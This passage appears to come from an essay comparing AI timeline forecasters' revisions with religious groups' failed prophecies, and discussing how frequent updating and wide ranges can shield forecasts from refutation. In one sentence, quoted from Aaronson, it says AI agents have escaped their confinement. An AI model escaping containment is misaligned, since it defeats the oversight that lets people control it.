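In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) recalls that for a year and a half he was one of the main people arguing that AI models were less useful at work because they could not learn as people do. He still believes this, and calls it naive to think that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar jobs. But he has changed his view of how quickly AI research itself could be automated, even though he had something to lose by doing so. People who defend a date because it has become part of their identity should find this sort of reversal difficult.

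However, Patel's essay relies on the same METR report as the AI Futures Project's forecast, and he thanks Thomas Larsen, who works at the project, for helping with significant parts of the research and writing. The two November revisions are therefore not independent, and counting them separately would count some of the evidence twice.

Two weeks later Patel hosted a debate between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate work. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. If money determined forecasts, the co-founder of an automation company should have given the earlier date.

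Erdil and Lifland had disagreed before. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* traces their difference to how much they think benchmarks reveal about progress towards human-level AI, and says Erdil had argued for timelines of several decades. His median of 14 years is shorter than that, so he may have moved his date earlier too, unless he was talking about a different kind of AI. Two people can therefore see the same results and both move their dates earlier, but remain many years apart because they interpret the results differently.

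### Comparison with failed prophecies

AI forecasters have responded in some of the same ways as the religious movements. They have set new dates, as Jensen did, and questioned whether a failed prediction measured the right thing. "AI 2027" overestimated how many Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem. In their August 2026 update, the forecasters wondered whether they should have chosen a different measure, because AI seemed far more prominent to them than the poll suggested. A commenter objected that their impressions came from an unusual circle of people. One of the forecasters agreed that, without other evidence, readers should trust the poll.

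Readers can also take a title as a firmer prediction than was meant. The AI Futures Project complains that journalists treated 2027 as a confident prediction, when it was the authors' most likely single year and Kokotajlo's median was 2028. The most likely year can come before the median when a forecast gives substantial probability to much later dates. The leaders of the Jehovah's Witnesses could have made a similar complaint about 1975, but "AI 2027" discussed its uncertainty when it came out, and the authors published their probabilities, so readers could check the claim themselves.

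The groups differ more clearly in when they revised their dates. Miller's followers, the Witnesses and Jensen mostly chose new dates after the old ones had failed, while Kokotajlo, Lifland and Patel changed theirs beforehand. Kokotajlo and Lifland have moved theirs both earlier and later. They could revise early because they could observe AI progress in the meantime, whereas Miller's followers in 1843 had no comparable way to measure progress toward the Second Coming. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and they raised the figure to about 75% in July. The result depends on how they combine the predictions, since a simple average already gave 75% in February, but others can redo the calculation.

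The comparison is a little unfair to the believers, because most of the AI forecasters' original dates are still in the future. Nobody knows how the forecasters will behave if 2027 and 2030 pass uneventfully. Jensen's followers were still calm and busy a month before the war they expected.

### Whether updating protects a forecast

A forecaster who publishes a new date every few months may never have to admit that one was wrong. Suppose someone always gives AGI an even chance of arriving within three years and updates the date each quarter. The latest date is always in the future, and each change is so small that nobody would call it a failure. The forecaster could go on believing for decades that AGI is near.

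The remedy is to score the old forecasts too. If a forecaster repeatedly gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within three years, and those odds are right, AGI will fail to arrive in four consecutive three-year periods only one time in sixteen, and in eight only one time in 256. Frequent updating protects a belief only if readers look at just the latest date. Otherwise, it makes errors easier to detect because it leaves more forecasts to score.

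Wide ranges of dates also protect forecasts from being proved wrong, though less obviously. When a reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data would narrow its forecasts, the group replied that it should on average, but that the range might widen if AGI began to look further away. This is statistically sound, but it means that a year of disappointing progress can leave a forecaster with a belief that is harder to refute than the old one.

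Since August 2026 the group has also made its forecasts conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. If governments slow AI down and no superhuman researcher appears in 2027, the forecast will not have failed. Dorothy Martin's followers had a similar explanation when the flood they expected did not come, because they were told that their light had persuaded God to call it off. But the AI forecasters stated their condition in advance, and anyone will be able to see whether a government or company has imposed a pause. A partial slowdown would be harder to judge, because people could disagree about what would have happened without it.

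People who doubt that advanced AI is near can protect their views in the same way. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago he and his fellow computer scientists would have said the time to panic was when AI agents were escaping their confinement and solving Millennium Prize Problems. Both have now happened. Aaronson, who changed his own mind, complains of a "neverending shell game" in which people respond to each achievement by choosing another that AI has not yet managed.

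Several forecasts will soon reach their deadlines. Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave this about a 6% chance and expressed a wish that the company had also predicted some intermediate steps. In February 2024 Kokotajlo wrote that he expected to need his money within three years, because the chance of AGI would reach 50% at about that time. That forecast can still be checked in February 2027, even though he has given at least five other dates since making it.
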